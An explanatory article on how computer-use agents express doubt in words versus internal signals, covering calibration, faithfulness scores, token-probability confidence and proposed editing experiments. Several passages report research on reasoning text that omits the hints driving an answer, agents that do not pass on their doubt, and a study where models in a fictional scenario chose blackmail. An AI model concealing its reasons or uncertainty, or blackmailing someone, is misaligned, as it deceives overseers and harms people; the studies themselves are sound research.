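# Verbalized uncertainty and internal confidence in computer-use agents

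## Where doubt can appear in a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent, also called a GUI (graphical user interface) agent, is an AI model that operates software by taking in an image of the screen and then clicking, typing or scrolling. When the agent is unsure what a control (a button, icon, menu or switch) does, it may express that doubt in words, either as a hedge such as "this is probably the export button" or as a percentage when asked for one. This is called verbalized uncertainty, or stated confidence. Doubt may also appear in the probabilities the model assigns to its own output, in how much its answers vary over repeated runs, or in the numbers inside the network. An estimate based on any of these is called internal confidence. Stated and internal confidence can disagree, which matters because a person supervising an agent usually sees only the words.

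### One step of the agent's work

An agent works in a loop. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, wrote that loop down formally for an agent of the same name from the company ByteDance. At step n the model receives the user's instruction, its own earlier thoughts and actions, the last few screenshots and the current screenshot oₙ. It then generates a thought tₙ, followed by an action aₙ, with probability

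P(tₙ, aₙ | instruction, earlier thoughts and actions, recent screenshots, oₙ).

The thought is the agent's reasoning text, also called its chain of thought. The model produces the action with the thought in its context, so a written doubt could change the action, though the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. The action comes from a fixed list that includes Click(x, y), Type(content), Scroll and CallUser(), which hands control to a person. Qin and colleagues intended CallUser() for obstacles such as a login page.

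Commercial agents follow the same pattern. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, shows a typical response to a request for a cat picture. Claude writes one sentence about opening the web browser, then requests a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. The developer's program performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. Claude often returns several actions at once, so one sentence may be the only text accompanying a click, some typing and a request for the next screenshot.

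Some agents get a text description of the interface along with the screenshot, or instead of it. In one setup that OpenAI documents, the model reads the text of a web page and a list of its elements, such as a button labelled "Create badge", and picks an element by name. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends another approach, in which the model writes a script that operates the interface. Both approaches make doubt harder to detect, because a confidence score that depends on the digits of a click position can't be computed when the agent picks from a list, and a script may contain a dozen positions or none. Most measurements of agents' confidence come from the simplest case, one screenshot and one click.

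### Three doubts about one icon

Suppose a biologist asks an agent to export an image from a microscopy program the agent hasn't seen before. No button is labelled "Export", but the toolbar has an icon of two overlapping squares. The icon might export the image, duplicate it, as a similar icon does in many programs, or merge two colour channels, which overlapping squares could also represent. An unwanted duplicate would do little harm, but if the agent merged the channels and then saved the file, the biologist could lose some data. Such ambiguity is common enough that *HATS* (2026), a method for generating training data for GUI agents, has a category for it, with the example of a "+" button that creates a folder on one screen and adds a contact on another.

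Besides doubting what the icon does, the agent could be unsure where to click or what the biologist wants. Grounding, the step from "click the export icon" to the right spot on the screen, is hard when icons are small, and Qin and colleagues mention icons of 10 × 10 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen. The biologist may want the raw intensities in a TIFF file or a small PNG for a slide, and has not said which.

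An agent can be certain where a control is and still be wrong about what it does. The best evidence that locating a control and predicting its effect are separate abilities comes from *AutoGUI-v2* (2026), a benchmark of 2,753 tasks designed around controls that look alike but do different things. In one kind of task, the model reads a description of a function and locates the control. In the other, the control is highlighted, and the model chooses among descriptions of what will happen if someone operates it. On single controls, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B was better at locating them, with 71.1% correct to 67.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini was better at predicting the outcome, with 70.3% to Qwen's 61.3%.

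OpenAI's GPT-5 shows a far wider gap on the same benchmark, with 66.5% on outcomes and 3.8% on location, but the location score is suspect. *AutoGUI-v2* also reports only 26.5% for GPT-5 on ScreenSpot-v2, an easier test of clicking, while *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.0% on that test for the later GPT-5.4. Progress between the two models may explain part of the difference, but a mismatch in how the test scaled the images or read the coordinates could also produce it.

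When models got the outcome wrong, they often chose the description of a lookalike control. Gemini did so on 18.0% of the questions and chose the function of an unrelated control on 11.7%. GPT-5 split its errors almost evenly between the two, so lookalikes do not mislead every model to the same degree.

Agents are perhaps not puzzled by controls very often. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 3,483 questions from 292 applications, with a red box drawn around the control in question so that the models did not have to find it. The models were generally right about what individual controls do. They did worse at tracking the state of the system, choosing the right kind of interaction (a click or a double click, say) and judging whether a task was complete. Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones presumably recognise more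 icons. The overlapping squares are among the cases that remain unclear, because general knowledge of software supplies several plausible answers and the screenshot does not show which is right.

Doubt about what the user wants is a reason to ask the user. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report two numbers at every step, one for its confidence that the action moves the task forward and one for its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. A single confidence of 40% would not distinguish between these kinds of doubt. The agent might be facing many similar products in a web shop, in which case it should proceed carefully, or it might have a request for "a shirt" with no size, in which case it should ask. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) uses a similar distinction to have the agent choose between acting,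 asking the user and gathering evidence about the world.

*Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent* (Hao, Wang and Zhou, 2025) separates perceptual uncertainty, which comes from cluttered screens, from decision uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous tasks and complex reasoning. This division is workable for the paper's mobile agent, but it has no separate category for doubt about what a control does. The remedies suggest that such a category would be useful. To find a tiny icon, the agent can zoom in, and Anthropic provides a zoom action for this. To learn what the icon does, the agent can move the cursor over it, which may bring up a tooltip. Neither action resolves doubt about the task itself, such as which file format the user wants.

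### The signals and who can read them

A hedge is wording in the agent's text that signals doubt. Hedges take no extra work to collect, but somebody has to decide how much doubt a word like "probably" expresses. A developer can avoid that problem by instructing the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, which the model generates like any other text.

Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to every candidate for the next token before it picks one. A token is a word, part of a word or perhaps a digit of a click position. Agreement among samples is a cruder measure, but it requires less access to the model. Researchers can, for example, run the model ten times on the same screenshot and count how many runs click in the same place. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as whether the click will be right, from the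 model's hidden states, which are the vectors of numbers at a given layer and token.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) group such methods by the access they need. Black-box methods use only the model's outputs, while white-box methods use token probabilities or internal states. All five signals are available with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Kumar and colleagues compared 27 confidence scores on four open-weight models. They could reach GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only through the companies' interfaces, which gave them text and coordinates, enough to compute eight of the scores.

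Outsiders who study closed models therefore cannot use probes, but they can sometimes get token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are logarithms of token probabilities). In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 returned logprobs once the user switched reasoning off, but stopped returning them when the user required output in a fixed data format. This restriction may affect computer-use agents, because a click normally reaches the developer's program as structured data.

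Repeated sampling works through any interface, but it needs a separate model call for each sample at every step. With five samples per step, a fifty-step task takes 250 calls instead of 50. Matsnev rules the method out for practical agents for this reason, but the extra calls are manageable in research, and Kumar and colleagues used repeated sampling for all three closed models.

Anthropic gives developers a summary of Claude's reasoning, never the raw chain of thought, and many of its models omit even the summary unless the developer requests it. The summary may leave out doubts expressed in the original reasoning, so a transcript without hedges is weak evidence that the model wrote none.

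### Calibrated statements and faithful ones

An agent's statements of confidence can be judged on calibration and faithfulness. They are calibrated if they match accuracy, so that 70% of the clicks to which the agent gives 70% confidence are right. They are faithful if they match the model's internal confidence, whether or not the model is right. Checking calibration requires a record of how the clicks turned out, while checking faithfulness requires a measurement of the model. Researchers usually measure faithfulness by the gap between how sure the wording sounds and how consistent the model's answers are when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

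Take the icon again, and suppose someone asks the model ten times, on the same screenshot, what the overlapping squares do.

| | The ten answers agree that the icon exports | The ten answers scatter over export, duplicate and merge |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent writes "I'm not sure what this icon does"** | Doubt in the words only. The hedge is unfaithful. | Doubt in the words and inside. The hedge is faithful. |
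| **The agent writes "I'll click the export icon"** | No doubt in either. The plain wording is faithful, even if the icon in fact merges channels. | Doubt inside only. The plain wording is unfaithful, even if the icon in fact exports. |

An agent's words can match its internal confidence whether or not it is right about what an icon does, so an agent can be faithful without being calibrated, or the reverse. An agent that says it is "70% sure" of every click and gets 70% of its clicks right is perfectly calibrated. But if its repeated answers are unanimous about some icons and scattered about others, the constant 70% misreports its internal confidence nearly every time. Another agent might always give the same answer when asked again, never hedge, and be wrong half the time. Its wording faithfully reports its internal confidence, but that confidence is poorly calibrated.

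Verbalized uncertainty and internal confidence also have to be compared on the same question. Suppose the agent writes that it is unsure what an icon does, but clicks it in all ten runs because nothing else on the toolbar looks more promising. If internal confidence is measured by how consistently it clicks the icon, the agent appears fully confident and the hedge looks unfaithful. But the hedge is about the icon's function, and if the agent were asked about that ten times, its answers might vary as much as the hedge implies.

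### Ranking the clicks and matching their accuracy

Testing a confidence signal requires knowing which clicks were right. The usual rule counts a click as right if it falls inside the box around the target control. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) applies this rule to 1,581 tasks from professional programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. The rule treats a click two pixels outside the box the same as a click on an unrelated button, though the first may do nothing and the second, as Kumar and colleagues point out, may trigger an unintended action.

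For example, an agent might make four clicks, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6 in the two that were right and 0.7 and 0.3 in the two that were wrong.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right click has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two right clicks score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong clicks score 0.7 and 0.3, the right click has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7. That is three pairs out of four, so AUROC is 0.75.

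Calibration concerns the size of the numbers. The mean confidence is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.625, and the accuracy is 0.5, so the agent is overconfident by 0.125. With more clicks, researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error, which Matsnev gives as

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of clicks in bin b and N the total. The result depends on the bins. With all four clicks in one bin, the error is 0.125; with each click in a bin of its own, it is 0.375. Small samples make this measure unreliable.

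Halving all four scores leaves AUROC at 0.75, since the order has not changed, but mean confidence drops to about 0.31 and the agent is now underconfident. Giving every click a score of 0.5 makes mean confidence match accuracy exactly, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because the scores no longer help identify which clicks to distrust. Real systems can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. Kumar and colleagues found that scores based on hidden states often ranked errors well, yet had calibration errors above 0.40 in several tests where the agents' accuracy was low. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, describe the reverse in language models that choose among several attempts at a question: methods with well-calibrated confidence often struggled to tell right attempts from wrong ones. Someone who can review only the ten most doubtful clicks of the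 day needs a good AUROC. A rule like "ask the user whenever confidence is below 50%" also needs good calibration, because it assumes that clicks scored at 50% are right about half the time.

Both measures apply to single clicks, but a task is a series of clicks. Lin and colleagues show that calibration at every step does not guarantee calibration for the whole task. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which must go right, and the agent is 90% confident at each step and right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes about 35% of its tasks. If the errors all fall in the same tenth of the runs, it completes 90%. If every run contains exactly one error, it completes none. The agent is equally well calibrated at each step in all three cases.

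## Measuring whether a written hedge is faithful

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced a score between 0 and 1 that compares a model's hedges with its internal confidence. They designed it for short factual questions such as "When was Barack Obama born?", but it also works for a claim about what a control does. Several later studies use or adapt the score.

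### Scoring one statement

The method first extracts the assertions from a response. An assertion is a claim without its hedge, so "This icon probably exports the image" contains the assertion "this icon exports the image".

The next step estimates the model's intrinsic confidence in the assertion, which is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it. Yona and colleagues asked the model each question another 20 times, and a second language model, Gemini Ultra, judged whether each new answer contradicted the original one. For an assertion A and k further answers,

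conf(A) = 1 − (number of answers that contradict A) / k.

Extra detail does not lower the confidence score, because an answer of "August 4, 1961" does not contradict "1961". When the researchers judged 100 examples by hand, the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with those from the judge model.

Decisiveness is how sure the wording sounds. Yona and colleagues define it as the probability a reader would give to the assertion after reading only the response, and the judge model estimates this too. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence over the n assertions in the response:

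faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|.

The score falls if the model hedges a claim it is sure of, and equally if it states a shaky claim flatly.

When the agent is asked ten times what the icon of two overlapping squares does, it answers four times that the icon exports the image and six times that it duplicates the image or merges channels, so its confidence in "exports" is 0.4. If readers take "this probably exports the image" to mean a 70% chance, the gap is 0.3 and the statement scores 0.7. If they take "this exports the image" to mean 95%, the gap is 0.55 and the score is 0.45.

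Now suppose the icon merges channels, but nine of the ten answers say it exports. The agent's confidence in "exports" is 0.9. If it writes "this almost certainly exports the image", and that wording is read as 0.9, the statement gets a perfect score of 1 even though it is false. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. A faithful statement helps the biologist predict what the agent would say if asked again, but it can't reveal an error that the agent makes nearly every time.

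Measured intrinsic confidence also depends on the number of answers sampled and the randomness of the sampling. With ten answers, a measured 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the score of 0.7 for "probably" could easily have been 0.55 or 0.85. At the lowest randomness setting, the model picks the most likely token every time, so the answers are nearly identical and measured confidence rises to 1, although the model itself has not changed.

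An agent looking at an unfamiliar toolbar may give many answers such as "I can't tell what this icon does", which are also a problem for the formula above. Suppose four answers say "exports", three say "duplicates" and three say the model can't tell. Only three contradict "exports", so the formula gives 0.7. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) instead check whether each answer supports the assertion, and they count an answer that neither supports nor contradicts it as half. Their rule gives 0.55, which seems closer to what most people would mean by the model's confidence here.

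### Averaging over levels of confidence

Averaging faithfulness over many answers can be misleading. A model that never hedges has decisiveness close to 1 on every answer, so its average faithfulness is about the same as its average confidence. It would score 0.9 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones without any change in how it writes.

Yona and colleagues therefore use a variant called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and weight the bins equally. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin, about 0.95 in the highest, and 0.5 overall.

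The 2024 paper treats 0.5 as the baseline score for a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, and the 2026 paper repeats this. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that never hedges does score 0.5, but other uninformative strategies score higher. Random decisiveness between 0 and 1 has an expected score of about 0.67, because two such numbers differ by a third on average. Adding "it's about fifty-fifty" to every answer scores 0.75, because confidence is on average 0.25 away from 0.5. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't establish that a model's hedges track its confidence. Establishing that requires checking whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence.

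Yona and colleagues (2024) tested five models of the Gemini and GPT families. With an ordinary prompt, none of them hedged, even on questions where their repeated answers disagreed. Their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. Instructions to hedge when uncertain raised the best scores to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, because the models hedged some answers they were sure of and stated some uncertain ones flatly.

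Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several prompts for each dataset. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was only −0.22 to 0.23, so the prompts had mostly made the models hedge more without matching their hedging to their confidence.

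Yona and colleagues (May 2026) give 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range for state-of-the-art models and interpret it as weak alignment. The range summarises earlier work rather than new measurements. It is close to the 2024 and 2025 results, so it may not describe current models.

### What "probably" is worth

The decisiveness rating is perhaps the weakest part of the score. Liu and colleagues added hedges such as "I think" to 300 answers and compared the judge's ratings with a survey of how people read the same phrases. The 2024 study's rating method correlated at only 0.21 with the survey, although Yona and colleagues had reported general agreement on a smaller sample. Liu and colleagues' own method reached 0.665. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.884 on short texts with a newer judge model. The 2024 scores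 for hedged answers therefore deserve some caution. The finding that models didn't hedge without being told to is more reliable, because a judge can detect the absence of hedges without rating their strength accurately.

Human readings may be the wrong standard for judging hedges. A model could use "perhaps" only when it is 80% confident, and anyone who knew this could interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge phrase, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences containing it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence when it used the phrase again.

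The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within one dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different dataset. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but the values of its phrases were so close together that a reader would learn little from which one it chose. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan counted as a separate phrase. Without those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

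If computer-use agents behave the same way, a supervisor can learn something from whether an agent hedges, but not much from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly". Agents may behave differently, because these models were answering questions and had been told to mark their uncertainty, while agents usually hedge without being asked.

A model might have an internal measure of its confidence and still put it into the wrong words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) isolated this step by giving nine models the probabilities to describe. Each model saw 100 simulated predictions of an event such as a flood and chose a phrase from a list running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually repeated their choice when they saw the same input again, but across inputs the order of their phrases often didn't match the order of the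 underlying numbers. They did worse when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Supplying the relevant statistics directly did not fix the problem, so at least part of the failure lies in turning numbers into words. Most of the nine models were small, but they included GPT-5.4.

### Where a stated percentage comes from

When asked how confident they are, models tend to state percentages that are too high. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that inflate these percentages. They studied two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then, in a second turn, rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99.

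The researchers needed a signal they could trace through the network, so they used the scores (logits) that the model gives to possible next tokens just before it writes the number. They subtracted the average score of six low numbers, such as 10 and 15, from the average score of six high ones, such as 85 and 90. Changes in this difference correlated with changes in the stated number at 0.815 for Qwen and 0.734 for Llama.

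Zhao and colleagues then took questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the transcript with the correct one, leaving everything else unchanged. In some cases, this made the model's confidence drop sharply. They kept those cases and traced which connections inside the network produced the drop.

Fewer than 0.6% of the network's connections, mostly in the middle and later layers, were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the signal, and removing them eliminated 74 to 79% of it. The components involved were largely the same across all three question sets. A check on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found a similar pattern.

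In one control, the researchers replaced the model's wrong answer with other text. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". Replacing this with the correct answer, "politician", lowered the confidence signal, but so did replacing it with "priest", which is wrong but plausible, or "board game", which is unrelated. Across all cases, the signal fell by an average of 8.50 for correct answers, 7.71 for plausible wrong ones and 8.68 for unrelated ones. The researchers had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence, so the first drop was expected, but the other two suggest that these components respond to whether the answer is the model's own and hardly at all to whether it is true.

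Zhao and colleagues reduced the inflation by subtracting an "overconfidence" direction from the activity of ten components while the model produced its rating. On the PopQA dataset, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The gains were smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where the lowest errors were 0.188 for Qwen and 0.074 for Llama.

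The study measured these gains with calibration error and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. Both can improve when an overconfident model lowers all its ratings, so the gains don't show that the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction applied to the finished ratings, did better than the best steering in all four comparisons. The researchers also didn't check the ratings against repeated answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time and rates it at 95 is overconfident but faithful, and the study doesn't distinguish this case from a model whose stated confidence exceeds its internal confidence.

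Other work also suggests that stated confidence is partly separate from the signals that predict accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises two such studies. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that a model computes its stated confidence while it generates the answer, stores it at token positions next to the answer and retrieves it when asked. Miao and Ungar (2026) found that stated confidence and calibration lie along perpendicular directions in the model's hidden states, so one can change without the other. A model could therefore hold useful information about its likely errors and still state an unrelated number.

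Training probably contributes to the inflation. Yona and colleagues (2026) point out that base models learn from confidently written internet text and rarely express doubt. They also cite evidence that then training these models to follow instructions damages uncertainty signals that were fairly good. Zhao and colleagues cite similar findings about training on human preferences, but they examined only finished models, so they could not see when the inflation arose.

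Like the models in this experiment, an agent asked to rate its click already has its own choice in the transcript, and it may rate the click highly because it made that choice. However, nobody has shown that the same components are involved in an agent that reads screenshots, and the models here were text-only and far smaller than current commercial agents.

### Hesitation without doubt, and doubt without hesitation

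Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, often use phrases like "wait" and "maybe I should check". Gani and colleagues investigated whether such phrases reflect internal doubt. They compared two ordinary models with versions trained further on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, this training lowered the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.804 to 0.463, but its internal confidence rose slightly on both measures, from 0.841 to 0.888 and from 0.739 to 0.787. The decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.959 to 0.584, while its confidence rose on one measure and fell by about 0.09 on the other.

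The models seem to have learned to sound hesitant by imitating a hesitant teacher. However, both confidence measures in this comparison rely on token probabilities, and a model can assign a high probability to the words "I'm not sure". High token probabilities in a hesitant sentence show that the wording was predictable, but the model may still be uncertain about the answer.

Resampling avoids this problem, and Gani and colleagues adapted it to long reasoning for their main experiments. They stop the text just before a given step, generate ten continuations from that point and count how many are consistent with the original step. Keeping the earlier text fixed matters because two complete runs may take different routes and have no corresponding steps to compare. Across individual steps, decisiveness had a correlation of only 0.16 with confidence measured this way, compared with 0.45 for confidence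 from token probabilities and 0.21 for a measure that also uses hidden states. Because the results differ this much, a hedge that looks faithful by one measure may look unfaithful by another.

Prompting doesn't seem to make reasoning models' hedges much more faithful. Liu and colleagues improved faithfulness by up to 61% in ordinary models with prompts that encouraged them to reflect on their confidence. Gani and colleagues tried one of these prompts on reasoning models and found almost no change on average. Fine-tuning may work better. However, Yona and colleagues (2026) cite two 2025 studies that found reasoning models better at expressing their confidence, so we can't conclude that reasoning makes hedges worthless.

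An agent can also have real doubt and not write it down. The simplest reason is that the action format doesn't require it to. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a search agent that may be unsure whether one search is enough or whether its sources conflict, while the next part of the system usually receives only the chosen query, the results and the final answer. Including a confidence score or a sentence about uncertainty is optional. A click records even less about the agent's doubt, because the coordinates are the same whether the agent was certain about the icon or picked it over two near-equal alternatives. If the agent wrote "I'll click the export icon" before the click, that sentence may already have left out the doubt.

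### Does reasoning text disclose what drove an answer?

Even a hedge that matches the model's internal confidence may have had no part in the decision. Researchers have studied a related question by planting an influence on the answer and checking whether the reasoning text mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of the cases in which it used one.

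Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a similar test with multiple-choice questions. When a cue in the prompt had influenced the answer, R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model. The difference between 39% and 59% presumably comes from which questions and hints each study used and what it counted as an acknowledgement, so neither figure is a fixed property of R1. Reasoning models seem to disclose more than their predecessors, but they still leave out a lot.

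Whether a model mentions an influence may depend on how the influence looks. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps the model mentions a misleading hint because it can argue against the hint, while a helpful one just makes the answer seem obvious. Similarly, an agent might discuss a warning dialog at length but not mention that it chose an icon because of a vague resemblance to another program.

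These rates don't carry over directly to hedges, because a hint is text in the prompt that the model can quote, whereas uncertainty about an icon is not written anywhere on the screen. The studies do show that a model's failure to mention an influence in its reasoning text is poor evidence that the influence was absent.

### Testing a hedge by editing it

A search found no studies that score the hedges agents write unprompted about on-screen controls. In the closest work on interfaces, Kumar and colleagues scored the confidence an agent stated when asked. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) defines a faithful step as one in which the agent relies on what the screen shows and its action matches the intention in its reasoning. An agent could meet both conditions and still write "probably" before every click, regardless of its confidence.

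Such a study could use existing methods for editing a model's reasoning text. Lanham and colleagues (2023), as described in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), cut reasoning short or introduced errors into it and found that models could still reach the correct answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) inserted individual sentences into the reasoning of models in a fictional scenario where they could blackmail someone. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail, while sentences that identified leverage over the victim had a larger effect. A sentence that reads like a motive can therefore have little influence on the decision, and the same might be true of a hedge like "I'm not sure what this icon does."

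For a computer-use agent, the test could begin with a saved step in which the agent wrote "The overlapping squares probably export the image" and then clicked. To measure faithfulness, researchers first restore the same screenshot and history and have the agent explain the icon ten or more times. They then compare the share of explanations that give "export" as the icon's function with the probability readers take "probably" to mean. They need to resample the explanation as well as the click because the hedge is about what the icon does.

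The second part measures whether the hedge affects the action. The agent continues 20 times from its original reasoning text and 20 times from a copy with "probably" deleted. The researchers record each proposed action without carrying it out, so no image gets damaged. Suppose the agent clicks at once in 12 runs with the hedge and 18 without it, and in the rest it hovers over the icon or asks the user. This would suggest that the hedge makes the agent more careful, but a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen if the hedge had no effect. The researchers would need more runs, or many steps like this one, before drawing a conclusion.

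Researchers would also insert hedges where the agent wrote none. These would ideally come from other runs of the same agent, because a phrase it would never write could change its behaviour just by being odd. Inserting a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "The toolbar is at the top of the window", would show how much any insertion disturbs the action. Another useful control is a hedge about something else, such as the file format. If that also makes the agent hover over the icon, the agent is reacting to the doubtful tone and not to the specific doubt about the icon.

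If researchers delete a hedge, the agent may express the same doubt again in its next sentence. The runs with and without the deletion will then look alike even if the doubt matters a great deal. Researchers should check the continuations for new hedges and separately report the runs that contain none. This comparison is imperfect because runs in which the doubt does not return may differ in other ways.

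The two parts of the test can give different results. A hedge might match the spread of the agent's explanations but have no effect on what it clicks. Similarly, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models failed to abstain even though their confidence signals were intact. The hedge would still be worth showing to the biologist, who could stop the agent before it merged the channels. A hedge learned as a habit might fail the first part but pass the second, if writing "I'm not sure" leads the agent to check the tooltip of an icon it can already identify.

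Outsiders can run the whole test only on models that let them edit the raw reasoning and continue from it, which in practice means open-weight models. With Claude, for example, they see at most a summary of the reasoning, and deleting a hedge from the summary would not remove it from the raw reasoning that preceded the click.

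## Confidence read from the probabilities of an action

With an open-weight model, researchers can compute a confidence score for every click from the probabilities the model assigned to the action's tokens. This works even if the agent wrote nothing about its doubts, and it doesn't require extra runs or asking the agent how confident it is. The score depends heavily on which tokens researchers include and on what the agent wrote before them.

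### From digits to a score

Agents write a click position as text. Some models give pixels, some give fractions of the screen such as "[0.71, 0.23]", and others use a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction. On such a grid each digit is usually one token, so a horizontal position of 502 takes three. The model chooses the 5, then the 0 given the 5, then the 2 given both, and the probability of the whole number is the product

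P(502) = P(5) × P(0 | 5) × P(2 | 5, 0).

If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.135. Products like this shrink as the output gets longer, so researchers often take an average instead. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, use three scores, all of which rise with uncertainty. For an output of L tokens y₁ … y_L, they are

- sequence probability: −Σ log p(yᵢ)
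- perplexity (strictly, its logarithm): −(1/L) Σ log p(yᵢ)
- mean token entropy: (1/L) Σ Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = −Σ p(v) log p(v) over every token v that could have come at position i.

The first two measures use only the probabilities of the tokens the model chose, while entropy also uses the probabilities of the alternatives. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is one bit when the probability is split evenly between two digits and about 3.3 bits when it is split evenly among all ten.

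An agent's response contains the digits of the click position along with brackets, the name of the action and sometimes a sentence of explanation, and most of this other text is easy to predict. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Reliable Negatives*, found that 71.5% of coordinate tokens on the ScreenSpot-v2 test had probabilities below 0.6, while 78.1% of the other tokens were above 0.9. Averaging over the whole response therefore hides much of the uncertainty about the position. In *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, for example, the agent MAI-UI-8B had a mean token probability of 0.952 on ScreenSpot-v2, where 94.5% of its clicks were right, and 0.939 on the professional programs of ScreenSpot-Pro, where only 49.4% were right.

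Averaging over only the coordinate tokens works better than averaging over the whole response. When Liu, Tang and colleagues sampled 12 clicks per task and kept the one with the highest score, that click was correct 83.9% of the time with the coordinate average and 78.6% with the whole-response average.

### What each digit is worth

Even the coordinate average gives all digits equal weight. An even split between 5 and 6 has one bit of entropy whichever digit it affects. On a screen 1,000 pixels wide, that split in the hundreds place puts the two possible clicks 100 pixels apart, probably on different controls, while in the units place it puts them only one pixel apart.

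*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (September 2026) corrects for this with place-aware coordinate entropy, or PACE. The method computes the entropy H_k of each digit, weights it by the digit's place value v_k (100, 10 or 1) and changes the sign, so that higher scores mean more confidence:

PACE = −Σ v_kᵅ H_k / Σ v_kᵅ.

The sums run over the digits of both coordinates. With α = 1, the paper's standard setting, the hundreds digit gets 90% of the weight. With α = 0, all digits count equally, which gives plain coordinate entropy.

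Two clicks by the agent EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata show the difference. The entropies below use natural logarithms, so an even split among ten digits would have an entropy of 2.30. The tens-digit entropies follow from the two averages.

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right click** | 0.19 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| **Wrong click** | 2.06 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

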